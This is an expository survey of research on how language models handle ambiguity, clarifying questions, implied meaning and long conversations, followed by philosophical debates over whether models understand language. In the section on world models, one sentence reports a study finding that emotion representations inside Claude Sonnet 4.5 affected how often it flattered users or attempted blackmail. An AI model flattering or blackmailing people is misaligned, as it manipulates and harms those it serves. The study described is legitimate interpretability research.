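| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The United States or Britain |
| Level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Europe, the Western Front or a single battle |

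Min and colleagues wanted programs to return every plausible answer, each paired with a rewritten question that it answers. That works for "Who played Annie?", but for "Who was the president?" the program would have to list everyone who has ever held the office. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed that the program instead ask the user a clarifying question to learn which reading they intend. The paper supplied clarifying questions for 5,653 ambiguous questions.

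Not every ambiguous question calls for this. Zhang and Choi (2023) checked a sample by hand in *Clarify When Necessary* and found that 44 per cent of the ambiguities from AmbigQA were like the one in "When did West Germany win the World Cup?", where a helpful person would give all three years.

### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

A system that gives a single answer without asking has to assume a reading. If the likeliest reading has probability *p*, the assumption is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so

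expected cost of guessing = (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong answer

Asking is better when a clarifying question costs less than this.

Suppose a user in London asks an assistant when the last train to Newport leaves. There is a Newport in Wales and another in Essex, and the assistant assigns an 85 per cent probability to the Welsh one. Answering a clarifying question would take the user half a minute, while missing the last train would waste two hours. The expected loss from guessing is 0.15 × 120 = 18 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the user asks how old Newport station is, a wrong answer might waste two minutes. The expected loss is then 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 minutes, which is less than the half minute a clarifying question would take, so the assistant should guess.

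By the same rule, guessing becomes worthwhile once confidence reaches 1 minus the ratio of the burden of asking to the harm of a wrong answer. This threshold is 99.6 per cent for the train and 75 per cent for the age of the station, so no single threshold suits both questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises systems that rely on one for this reason. Its method weighs the expected benefit of each clarifying question against the burden on the user.

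The rule also depends on the system being able to answer once the user has replied. Zhang and Choi point out that a model can be uncertain because a question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the facts. If the model has neither timetable, asking which Newport the user means only wastes half a minute.

In practice, *p* is unknown, so Zhang and Choi's method estimates the uncertainty from the model's own replies. The model writes a clarifying question, answers it several times as the user might, and groups the replies that mean the same thing. The program then calculates the entropy of the groups, using the same formula that Mo and colleagues used to measure the variety of translations, and asks the user if the entropy is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model produces eight replies. If seven mean Wales and one means Essex, the entropy is 0.38 and the system answers.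 If six mean Wales and two mean Essex, the entropy is 0.56 and the system asks. In Zhang and Choi's tests, a system that could ask about only 10 per cent of the inputs gained twice as much from its questions when it chose the inputs this way as when it chose them at random.

Entropy doesn't measure the stakes, however, so the system would ask for clarification as readily on a question about the age of the station as on one about the last train. It can also ask pointless questions, such as which Newport the user means when the last trains to both leave at 23:30.

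Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, deal with both problems by estimating what a reply would be worth. Their program works in four steps:

1. It has a language model list several things the user might want and judge how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It has the model propose clarifying questions and predict how the user would reply to each.
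3. It estimates how good the final answer would be with and without each reply.
4. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of asking.

They tested this on 2,000 ambiguous questions derived from AmbigQA. With the small model GPT-5.4-mini, two entropy-based rules came close to the program's accuracy but required 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

When users could correct a wrong answer, the program often answered immediately and waited for objections. People do this too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied conversations in which one person told another how to arrange blocks. The builders rarely asked about an ambiguous instruction. They acted on their best guess, which their partner could correct if it was wrong. Language models sometimes did ask, for example about the plane in which to mirror some blocks.

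Guessing works well with blocks because mistakes are visible and easy to undo. But a traveller who hears "23:30" can't tell that the assistant chose the wrong Newport. The assistant can at least state its assumption, as SHRDLU did by reporting how it had interpreted "it".

### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Each model first judged whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate test, it answered the questions, and another model checked its responses for clarifying questions. The table shows six of the ten models.

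| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions to which it replied with a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

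Eight of the ten models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification more than about 5 per cent of the time. Su and Cardie conclude that the models can detect ambiguity but don't indicate it in their responses.

The middle column suggests that this conclusion overrates the models. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its 69.7 per cent is not evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could to some extent, but their rates for ambiguous questions were only about 24 percentage points higher than for clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate of asking for clarification, but it also did so for 5.4 per cent of the clear questions, so even its asking had little to do with ambiguity.

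The study may also exaggerate how often the models made silent assumptions. A response would count as a direct answer even if it gave the answers for all three *Annie* films or made clear which film the model had assumed. And all ten models were at least a year old when the study appeared in May 2026.

### Conversations with a simulated user

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, published in November, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 over whole conversations, with a program playing the user. For example, "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" could be about Cristiano Ronaldo or the Brazilian Ronaldo Nazário, and the program might be set to mean the Brazilian. If the model asks which player the user means, the program tells it. If the model answers with Cristiano's goals, the program corrects it. If the model asks about something for which the program has no preference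 set, the program tells it to use its best judgement. The conversation ends when the model answers for the right player, or after ten turns.

The researchers called a conversation clean if the model made no wrong assumptions and asked no repeated or irrelevant questions. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on AmbigQA, and the middle three columns are averages per conversation. Irrelevant questions count for more if they came late in a conversation.

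| Instructions to the model | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Ask if entropy exceeds 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Dutta and colleagues created a separate simulated user for each reading of a question, so 1,142 questions became 3,649 conversations. If each answer fits only one reading, a program that always answers immediately will satisfy one user per question, or 31.3 per cent of users. GPT-5.4 scored 31.8 per cent, which suggests that it nearly always guessed. The score does not suggest that it guessed badly, because the test counted rare readings as heavily as common ones. Real users mostly mean the common reading, so they would probably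 have to correct the model less often.

The second row is more worrying. A model that asked one well-chosen question about each missing detail could have kept every conversation clean. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask, it made about a third as many wrong assumptions, but its average conversation more than doubled in length and the share of clean conversations fell. Dutta and colleagues describe the typical mistakes. After the user explains which sense of "why" they mean, for example, a model may keep asking about ever finer versions of the same distinction. It may also work out correctly what the user wants but still ask for confirmation.

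To write the tuned prompt, the researchers had an AI coding tool review 600 conversations, find recurring mistakes and draft instructions to prevent them. The improvement from 31.8 to 39.5 per cent required no change to the model. However, the 600 conversations came from the same three collections of questions used for testing, so some of the gain may not carry over to other questions.

Dutta and colleagues did not have people do the model's task, so it is unclear how well a competent human assistant would do. They also did not test the model on real users, who are less consistent than a program with a fixed list of preferences.

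In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and the models in only 2 per cent, which the paper presents as a sign that models clarify less than people. But the gap may reflect the different jobs of users and assistants. People who played the assistant in another set of conversations also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns.

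Other figures from the same logs do suggest a problem. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns when the assistant was a model, and in 3 per cent when it was a person. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, against 5 per cent for people. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, which differed between the two settings. Still, it looks as though human assistants ask clarifying questions no more often than models, but either need them less or ask them at better moments.

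### Implied meaning

Sometimes a speaker deliberately leaves out the main point and expects the listener to infer it. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), Betsy has been to a talent show where a friend, Alex, performed. When somebody asks how Alex's performance was, she replies, "Alex sang a song." The expected interpretation is that the performance was dull. If she replies instead that *Danny's* performance was excellent, she presumably doesn't want to talk about Alex's.

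The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences with maxims, rules that people expect one another to follow in conversation, such as being truthful, relevant and sufficiently informative. Betsy's first reply gives too little information and her second is irrelevant. A listener who assumes she is still trying to cooperate looks for a meaning that would explain why she broke the rule. Irony works similarly, since the speaker says something obviously untrue.

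Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, compared eight models with native speakers on dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. There were 60 multiple-choice items in each language, covering humour, irony and broken maxims. These are some of the English results:

| Who answered | Humour | Irony | Broken maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
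| Ten native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 48% | 47% |

Most of the models did worse than people, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on all three. In Chinese it again beat native speakers on humour and irony, and it came within a point of them on maxims. Its lead on humour may partly reflect memory, because the right answer was the punchline from the original script, and Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept the wording of the dialogue. The results for irony and maxims are better evidence because the researchers wrote those answer options themselves.

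Literal readings made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of people's. The difference was greatest for irony in Chinese, at 76 per cent for models and 15 per cent for people. Prompting the models to think about what the speaker believed and intended reduced their share. In the shorter, purpose-written items, many of the remaining mistakes were other wrong interpretations, so avoiding the literal reading was not enough to find the right one.

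Multiple-choice tests also make the task easier, because the implied meaning is always among the options. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two models work out for themselves what a text implied. People agreed with most of what the models found but consistently added more. The models inferred less than people did from texts rich in social detail, but people were more cautious than the models with short, factual texts.

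### Details from earlier in a conversation

A user may also leave something out because they have already mentioned it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so an assistant that recommends them has failed to take the earlier remark into account. The request seems complete, and nothing in it shows that the remark is relevant.

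Ye and colleagues wrote 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. Some tested whether a model would keep track of a price that the user had changed several times, or work out what "it" referred to after a long digression. The best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1 per cent of its responses. Ordinary conversations are probably much easier, because the researchers chose these 209 from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty. The scoring was also strict, since a single mistake made a whole response fail and some conversations had more than a hundred requirements.

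*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) isolates the effect of giving a model information in pieces. The researchers divided complete instructions, such as school arithmetic problems, into parts that a simulated user revealed one at a time. The first part gave the general aim and each later one added a detail, so the model eventually had the same information as in the original. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent. The models could evidently do many of these tasks when they had all the details at once, but they had trouble combining details that arrived separately, perhaps because they had settled on an answer too early.

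The remark needed to understand a question can be thousands of turns back. *RealCompanion* (2026) examined long conversations between people and AI companions. Most messages concerned the present, but for those that depended on memory, the last thousand turns contained everything needed in only 31 per cent of cases. Reaching 95 per cent took ten thousand turns. Few human friends would remember all of that either, though they would probably remember basic facts, such as whether the person has a cat.

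### Missing ability or the wrong incentives

The two main explanations for why models assume too much are that they may be unable to detect what a question leaves out and that their training may reward them for answering immediately.

Su and Cardie favour the second. Developers train models on people's ratings of their responses, and raters tend to prefer an answer over a clarifying question. Rewarding correct answers has a similar effect when a program scores only the first response. A clarifying question then earns nothing, like "I don't know", so the model learns to guess even when a mistake would waste two hours of the user's time.

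Several results fit this explanation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer clarifying questions as they increased its reasoning effort, and hardly any above the "low" setting. Extra reasoning should, if anything, reveal more ambiguity, but the model apparently used it to improve its answer. Prompts can also bring out abilities that models do not use by default. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did worse than people on irony with ordinary prompts, but matched them when the prompt drew on Grice's theory.

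But some models do lack the ability to recognise ambiguity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, tested three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of written questions. They measured how often a model rated an ambiguous question as more likely to be ambiguous than a clear one. The models scored between 50 and 55 per cent, where chance is 50. The researchers did somewhat better by making tiny changes to a question, such as "Who's" to "Who is", and checking whether the model's answers varied. This method reached 65 per cent at best, so the models' answers were only weak evidence of whether a question was ambiguous.

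A model may also lack the knowledge needed to recognize a second reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", whose answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with knowledge of only one of the films has no reason to ask which the user means, however strongly its training rewards asking. Tang and colleagues found that larger models' knowledge generally covered more of the valid answers to AmbigQA's questions, but even the strongest model tested covered far fewer than the full set.

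This complicates the objection that wider coverage multiplies possible readings. Learning about the 2016 film reveals that a question that seemed clear was ambiguous all along, and the model is better for being able to detect the ambiguity.

Incentives probably explain most of why capable models rarely ask clarifying questions. They less easily explain why GPT-5.4 asked so many useless ones when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask questions. Asking well requires identifying the detail that matters and remembering what the user has already settled. If training seldom rewarded good questions, a model may have had little practice at this, so the wrong incentives could also have left the ability undeveloped.

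The best evidence on what is missing comes from a second test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, in which a simulated robot had to prepare food for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent of the preferences. The ordinary version satisfied 56 to 59 per cent, with about a fifth as many questions, when software led it through listing what the user might want, predicting the user's replies and comparing the results. It had examples of other users' preferences but no extra training. The model could perform each step fairly well but did not combine them on its own. Models once needed similar help from software to plan in unfamiliar games, and within months GPT-6 Astra was doing much of that planning unprompted, but nobody has yet shown the same for asking questions.

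## Whether answering correctly amounts to understanding

Suppose a language model always chose the intended reading of a sentence and asked a clarifying question exactly when it needed to. Some critics would still deny that it understood anything. Whether they are right depends on which of three things they mean by understanding:

- Reliable use: the system answers correctly in cases unlike those it learned from.
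- An internal model: the system has internal states that correspond to the things the words describe, and it uses them to work out its answers.
- Meaning of its own: the words mean something to the system itself, or it experiences understanding them, instead of just producing text that means something to readers.

A program might work out which shops will run out of milk when a town's only bridge closes. It has the first kind of understanding if it also answers correctly about other towns, the second if something inside it represents roads and deliveries, and the third only if the word "milk" means milk in its answers.

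Researchers can test the first kind with new questions, as Jia and Liang did by adding misleading sentences to SQuAD. They can test the second by reading and altering a system's internal states. Researchers have no agreed test for the third, because two systems could differ in it and still give the same answers to every question.

General intelligence is an ability, so it directly requires only the first kind of understanding. The second matters because it helps predict whether a system will stay reliable when circumstances change. The third matters to general intelligence only if a system without it is bound to fail at something. Kelly and Dreyfus argued for such a limit, claiming that Watson could not judge relevance because nothing mattered to it.

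### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but people assume he didn't. Schank's programs could reach the same conclusion using a script, a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank wrote that one of the programs, SAM, understood stories about subjects it had knowledge of.

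In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle objected with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. He follows rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass back. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program, whether Schank's or SHRDLU, is not enough for understanding.

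The most common objection is the systems reply, which holds that the system as a whole understands Chinese even though Searle does not. The system includes Searle, the rules, the stored symbols and his working notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know which symbol meant "hamburger".

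John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the person who has memorised the rules Mr. Hyde and the process that person carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Dr. Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. The philosopher Jack Copeland later made a similar point, that something inside a person can have an ability the person lacks. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of the brain solve difficult equations so that people can catch cricket balls, though most of those people could not solve the equations themselves.

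This shows that Searle's answer does not refute the systems reply, but it doesn't show that the system understands. Searle fairly complained that the only reason to think so was that the system gave the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right answers are sufficient.

The thought experiment also relies on a misleading picture of the work involved. A language model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token it produces. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 4,000 years per token. People who imagine a man with a rule book picture something far simpler, which may be why they are confident that nothing in the room understands.

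Searle's Chinese room argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, because it assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. If Searle is right, a program could still pass every examination in Chinese, and carry out practical tasks such as planning a wedding in China, without understanding the language.

### Symbols without things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had defended Searle's argument, named a related difficulty the symbol grounding problem. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols. Grounding is the missing connection between words and the things they are about. Harnad did not think every word needed its own connection, because a learner who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

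The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, they distinguished form, the observable words of a text, from meaning, the relation between those words and what people intend to communicate with them. They argued that models cannot learn meaning because models learn from form alone, and meaning cannot be learned from form.

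The best-known illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can take the place of one of the two. It manages small talk well, but it has never seen a coconut, and its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick one out from other objects. When an islander who is being attacked by a bear asks for advice, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

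Unlike the Chinese room, the octopus story predicts that a system that has learned only from text should do badly when someone needs help in a new situation. That prediction has mostly been wrong for language models. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea suggests that a model could at least ask what colour the bear was before advising the islander whether to climb a tree. The octopus had heard only two people talking, while models have read what a great many people have written about bears, sticks and emergencies.

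The coconut is a better example of a limit, because a system that has only received text cannot point to a coconut on a beach, however well it writes about coconuts. That is a reason to give the system a camera and train it on pictures, as developers have since done with many models. The limit would prevent general intelligence only if nobody could later connect the system's words to the things they describe.

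### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller also imagined a system that learns a programming language by reading programs without seeing what they do. They argued that it could not learn to run them, because code does not contain instructions for its own interpretation. Critics pointed out that programmers often include tests in their code. A line such as "assert x == 3" after "x = 3" is a strong hint about what the equals sign does, since programmers write tests they expect to pass. Ordinary prose contains similar hints. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" equates two descriptions, and people are more likely to write it if it is true.

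Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much such hints can teach. They gave their imaginary learner a generous advantage. It can take any two expressions, ask whether they have the same value in a given context, and always get the correct answer. It has unlimited time, but it must eventually stop asking about an expression and store a representation of it. The learner succeeds if a program can then use the stored representations, without asking anything further, to decide correctly whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid:

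same value in context *c* ⇔ the program answers "yes" to (representation 1, representation 2, *c*)

Merrill and colleagues first show that the learner can always succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2 + 6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each has the same value as "2 + 6". It stops at the first match, "8", and stores that string's position in the order. "4 + 4" also leads to "8", so it gets the same number. The search must end, because the learner will eventually reach the original expression if nothing else matches first.

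The second result is negative and applies when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages whose programs check whether a number *n* is less than a constant *M*. Each program contains the value of *n* but not of *M*. *M* is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one language it is infinite.

Suppose the learner has asked about every *n* up to 1,000 and found the check true each time. *M* could still be 1,001, a million or infinite. If the learner stops there, it must store the same representation for all of these languages, although they differ on larger numbers. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, so no learner can succeed for every language in the family.

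The proof is sound, but it has less to do with grounding than it first appears. The learner fails because it must be exactly right in infinitely many contexts after finitely many observations. Someone who could run the programs and see their output would have the same difficulty, because each run also tests only one value of *n*. People learn their languages from finite evidence too, and nobody requires them to be certain about every possible context.

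Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code, if anything. In their model, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, not on the world. Their result shows that no number of true sentences is guaranteed to settle what every expression means, but it doesn't rule out a system that is right about nearly everything people ask.

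Even the positive result would not satisfy Bender and Koller, because the learner learns that "2 + 6" and "4 + 4" are equivalent but not that either has anything to do with eight coconuts. Whether it has learned any meaning depends on whether meaning can consist of such relations.

### Meaning as relations between concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that words can largely have meaning without reference to things in the world. Its example is the postage stamp, which most people picture as a small piece of gummed paper, but which could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only as an entry in a computer. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so people can't know the word by knowing a list of them. They know roughly that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.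 The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", which philosophers call its conceptual role.

People understand expressions that presumably have no referent, such as "aphid-sized accordion." Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, more important for some words than others. On their view, the octopus has some of the meaning of "coconut" but not all of it, just as people had some of the meaning of "water" before anyone discovered that it was H₂O.

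Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a system could learn such relations from text. People's concepts shape what they write, so a system could infer the concepts from the writing, much as astronomers worked out the law of gravity from the moon's movements. There is some evidence for this. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of how colours relate to one another. In other experiments, language models given only a few examples of how words matched a simple world could work out how related words matched it. This fits Harnad's idea that a few direct connections between words and the world can support many other words, and it suggests that the connections may be fairly easy to add once the relations are in place.

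Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that relations alone do not determine what a system is about, even for "and", the sort of word that suits the theory best. "*A* and *B*" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. Following this pattern isn't enough to mean "and", because an electrical circuit can follow it too, with its output on only when both inputs are on, without saying that anything is true.

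Piantadosi and Hill could answer that the relations among all the words in a language are far richer than this pattern, and that very little apart from the world we live in would fit them. That seems plausible, but it would mean only that the structure leaves few possibilities, not that it leaves just one. The objection also gives no reason to think the circuit would get any answer wrong.

Experts were divided on this question when Piantadosi and Hill wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the matter by examining models' internal representations rather than relying on thought experiments alone.

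### Looking for a model of the world

Researchers usually examine a representation by recording a model's internal vectors and training a simple program, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information about that fact.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2022. They trained it to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's discs. They gave it only lists of earlier moves, without the rules or a view of the board. Even so, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026), a simple probe can read the state of the whole board from the model's internal vectors with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

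Li and colleagues also edited the vectors so that the probe read a different board, for example with one disc changed from black to white. The model then predicted moves that were mostly legal on the edited board, although it had received the same list of moves. This showed that Othello-GPT used its representation of the board to predict moves. The probe alone could not show this, because a probe can find information that a model never uses.

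Good predictions do not guarantee such a representation. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan, and it learned to give directions that nearly always worked. The map they reconstructed from its directions included streets that did not exist, some of them running over other streets. The model's performance dropped sharply when they introduced detours. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained another model that predicted the paths of planets well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law implied by its answers looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity.

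These results show a real limit on ability. A model that relies on a patchwork of local regularities can navigate very well until a street closes. But the models were small and each learned from a single kind of data, so the results don't establish that large language models have the same weakness to the same degree.

Evidence on language models is harder to interpret. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could use Llama 2's vectors for names to predict where a place is or when a historical figure died. They described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested whether probes need a language model to make such predictions. He replaced Llama 2's vectors with static ones, which are the same in every sentence and depend only on which words tend to appear near each other.

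The table gives some of the results for places. A score of 1 means the probe's predictions were perfect, and a score of 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average location.

| Vectors given to the probe | Score for latitude | Score for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static, for the particular place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
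| Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The static vectors do surprisingly well because language varies with geography. For example, names of places further east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and names of places further west to those of American universities. Such associations indicate roughly which part of the world a place is in, which is most of the information the probe needs. Guessing the average location of places in each place's country would score 0.96 or more. Within countries, all the vectors were poor predictors of which places lay further north or east, though Llama 2's were the best.

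Barenholtz also trained probes on every continent but one and tested them on the one left out. Every probe, including Llama 2's, did worse than guessing that continent's average location. One would expect a proper map to do better on a new region, but the test may be too strict, since it assumes that a simple probe fitted to one part of the map will work for the rest. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe is not enough to show that language models have internal models, not that they lack them. Llama 2's much smaller error suggests it had learned something more precise than the static vectors contain.

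A similar problem arose with the short bAbI stories. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a program that worked out the state of the story from Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors with 98.1 per cent accuracy. The program did just as well, at 98.5 per cent, when given only the vectors for the words of the current sentence, before Qwen had processed them. It had evidently kept track of the story itself, so its success did not show that Qwen had done so. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that even when models contain such representations, they may be unable to use them in later predictions.

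Experiments that change a representation, like those of Li and colleagues, avoid much of this difficulty. Barenholtz cites a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found internal representations of emotions and reported that they affected its behaviour, including how often it flattered users or attempted blackmail. Static vectors could also identify the emotions in stories that never named them, with 41 to 51 per cent accuracy, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing among 12 emotions. But these vectors cannot explain why altering a representation inside Claude would change its behaviour. Barenholtz therefore expects experiments that alter representations to provide the best evidence about the models themselves.

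Probes of single names also miss any model of the world that a system builds while it works. For example, GPT-6 Astra built a model of the games in ARC-AGI-3 as a set of rules that anyone could read.

Language models therefore probably have the second kind of understanding to some degree, but unevenly. They should cope with changes that their training text did not cover where they have a coherent internal model, but are less likely to where they have only associations, even if their answers were just as fluent before the change.

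### The argument from speakers' intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument would apply even to a system with a perfect internal map. They argue that a person's words have literal meaning only if that person has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions, so the models' outputs are meaningless.

The case for the first premise starts with words whose content varies from one use to another. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, and remarks that he "is quite tall". What she has said depends on the comparison she had in mind. It is true if she meant that he is tall for a five-year-old and false if she meant that he is tall for a human being. Similarly, in "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably", "he" could be David or a man the speaker is pointing at.

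In another example, Sita believes that an animal is stuck in a window and says that a bat is stuck there. The object is actually a baseball bat, and her listeners think she means sports equipment, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her remark false, because she meant the animal. They extend the argument to all words. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, and any word could have had a different meaning, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply.

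For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that a thought about animals, and not one about sports equipment, causes Sita to say "bat". She doesn't need a conscious intention. They argue that a model has nothing equivalent, partly because it represents "bat" with the same vector for both senses.

That is true only of a word's initial vector. Attention then changes the vector to fit the context, as when "bank" appears in a sentence about a river. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) makes the same point about "racket", whose vectors separate during training into one group for noise and another for sports equipment. These differences affect what a model writes next, so they come close to the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. The two could still object that the vectors are about patterns of words and not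 about animals, but that objection returns to the grounding problem.

Stone and Stojnić themselves doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, and reject the first premise instead. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "rats". The sentence is false, not meaningless, and would be marked wrong in a quiz. "Rats" has its usual meaning even though the speaker did not intend to say it.

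They think rules of language also settle what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling and Stanley if she was doing something similar. Their most striking evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers tend to take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make sense. If readers were looking for what the speaker most likely meant, they would choose Thatcher.

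The slip of the tongue is a good counterexample to the claim that meaning *always* requires the matching intention, but the baseball bat example still suggests that intentions can decide between two established meanings. Both judgements can be right. If they are, a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning, but "Malik is quite tall" may have no definite meaning in isolation. Chatbots rarely produce isolated sentences, though. If a user has asked whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the question supplies the comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for this by excluding outputs that rely on a user's prompt, but that exception covers a large share of what chatbots write.

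Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a name can refer through its history of use in a community. Suppose Lucy knows of the mathematician Peano only from a web page that falsely says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano. A model also learned the name from people who used it for him, so on this account it could refer to him too. Steffen Koch defends a similar account. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They add that millions of people have been named "Muhammad", so the name's history alone does not determine which of them a model refers to.

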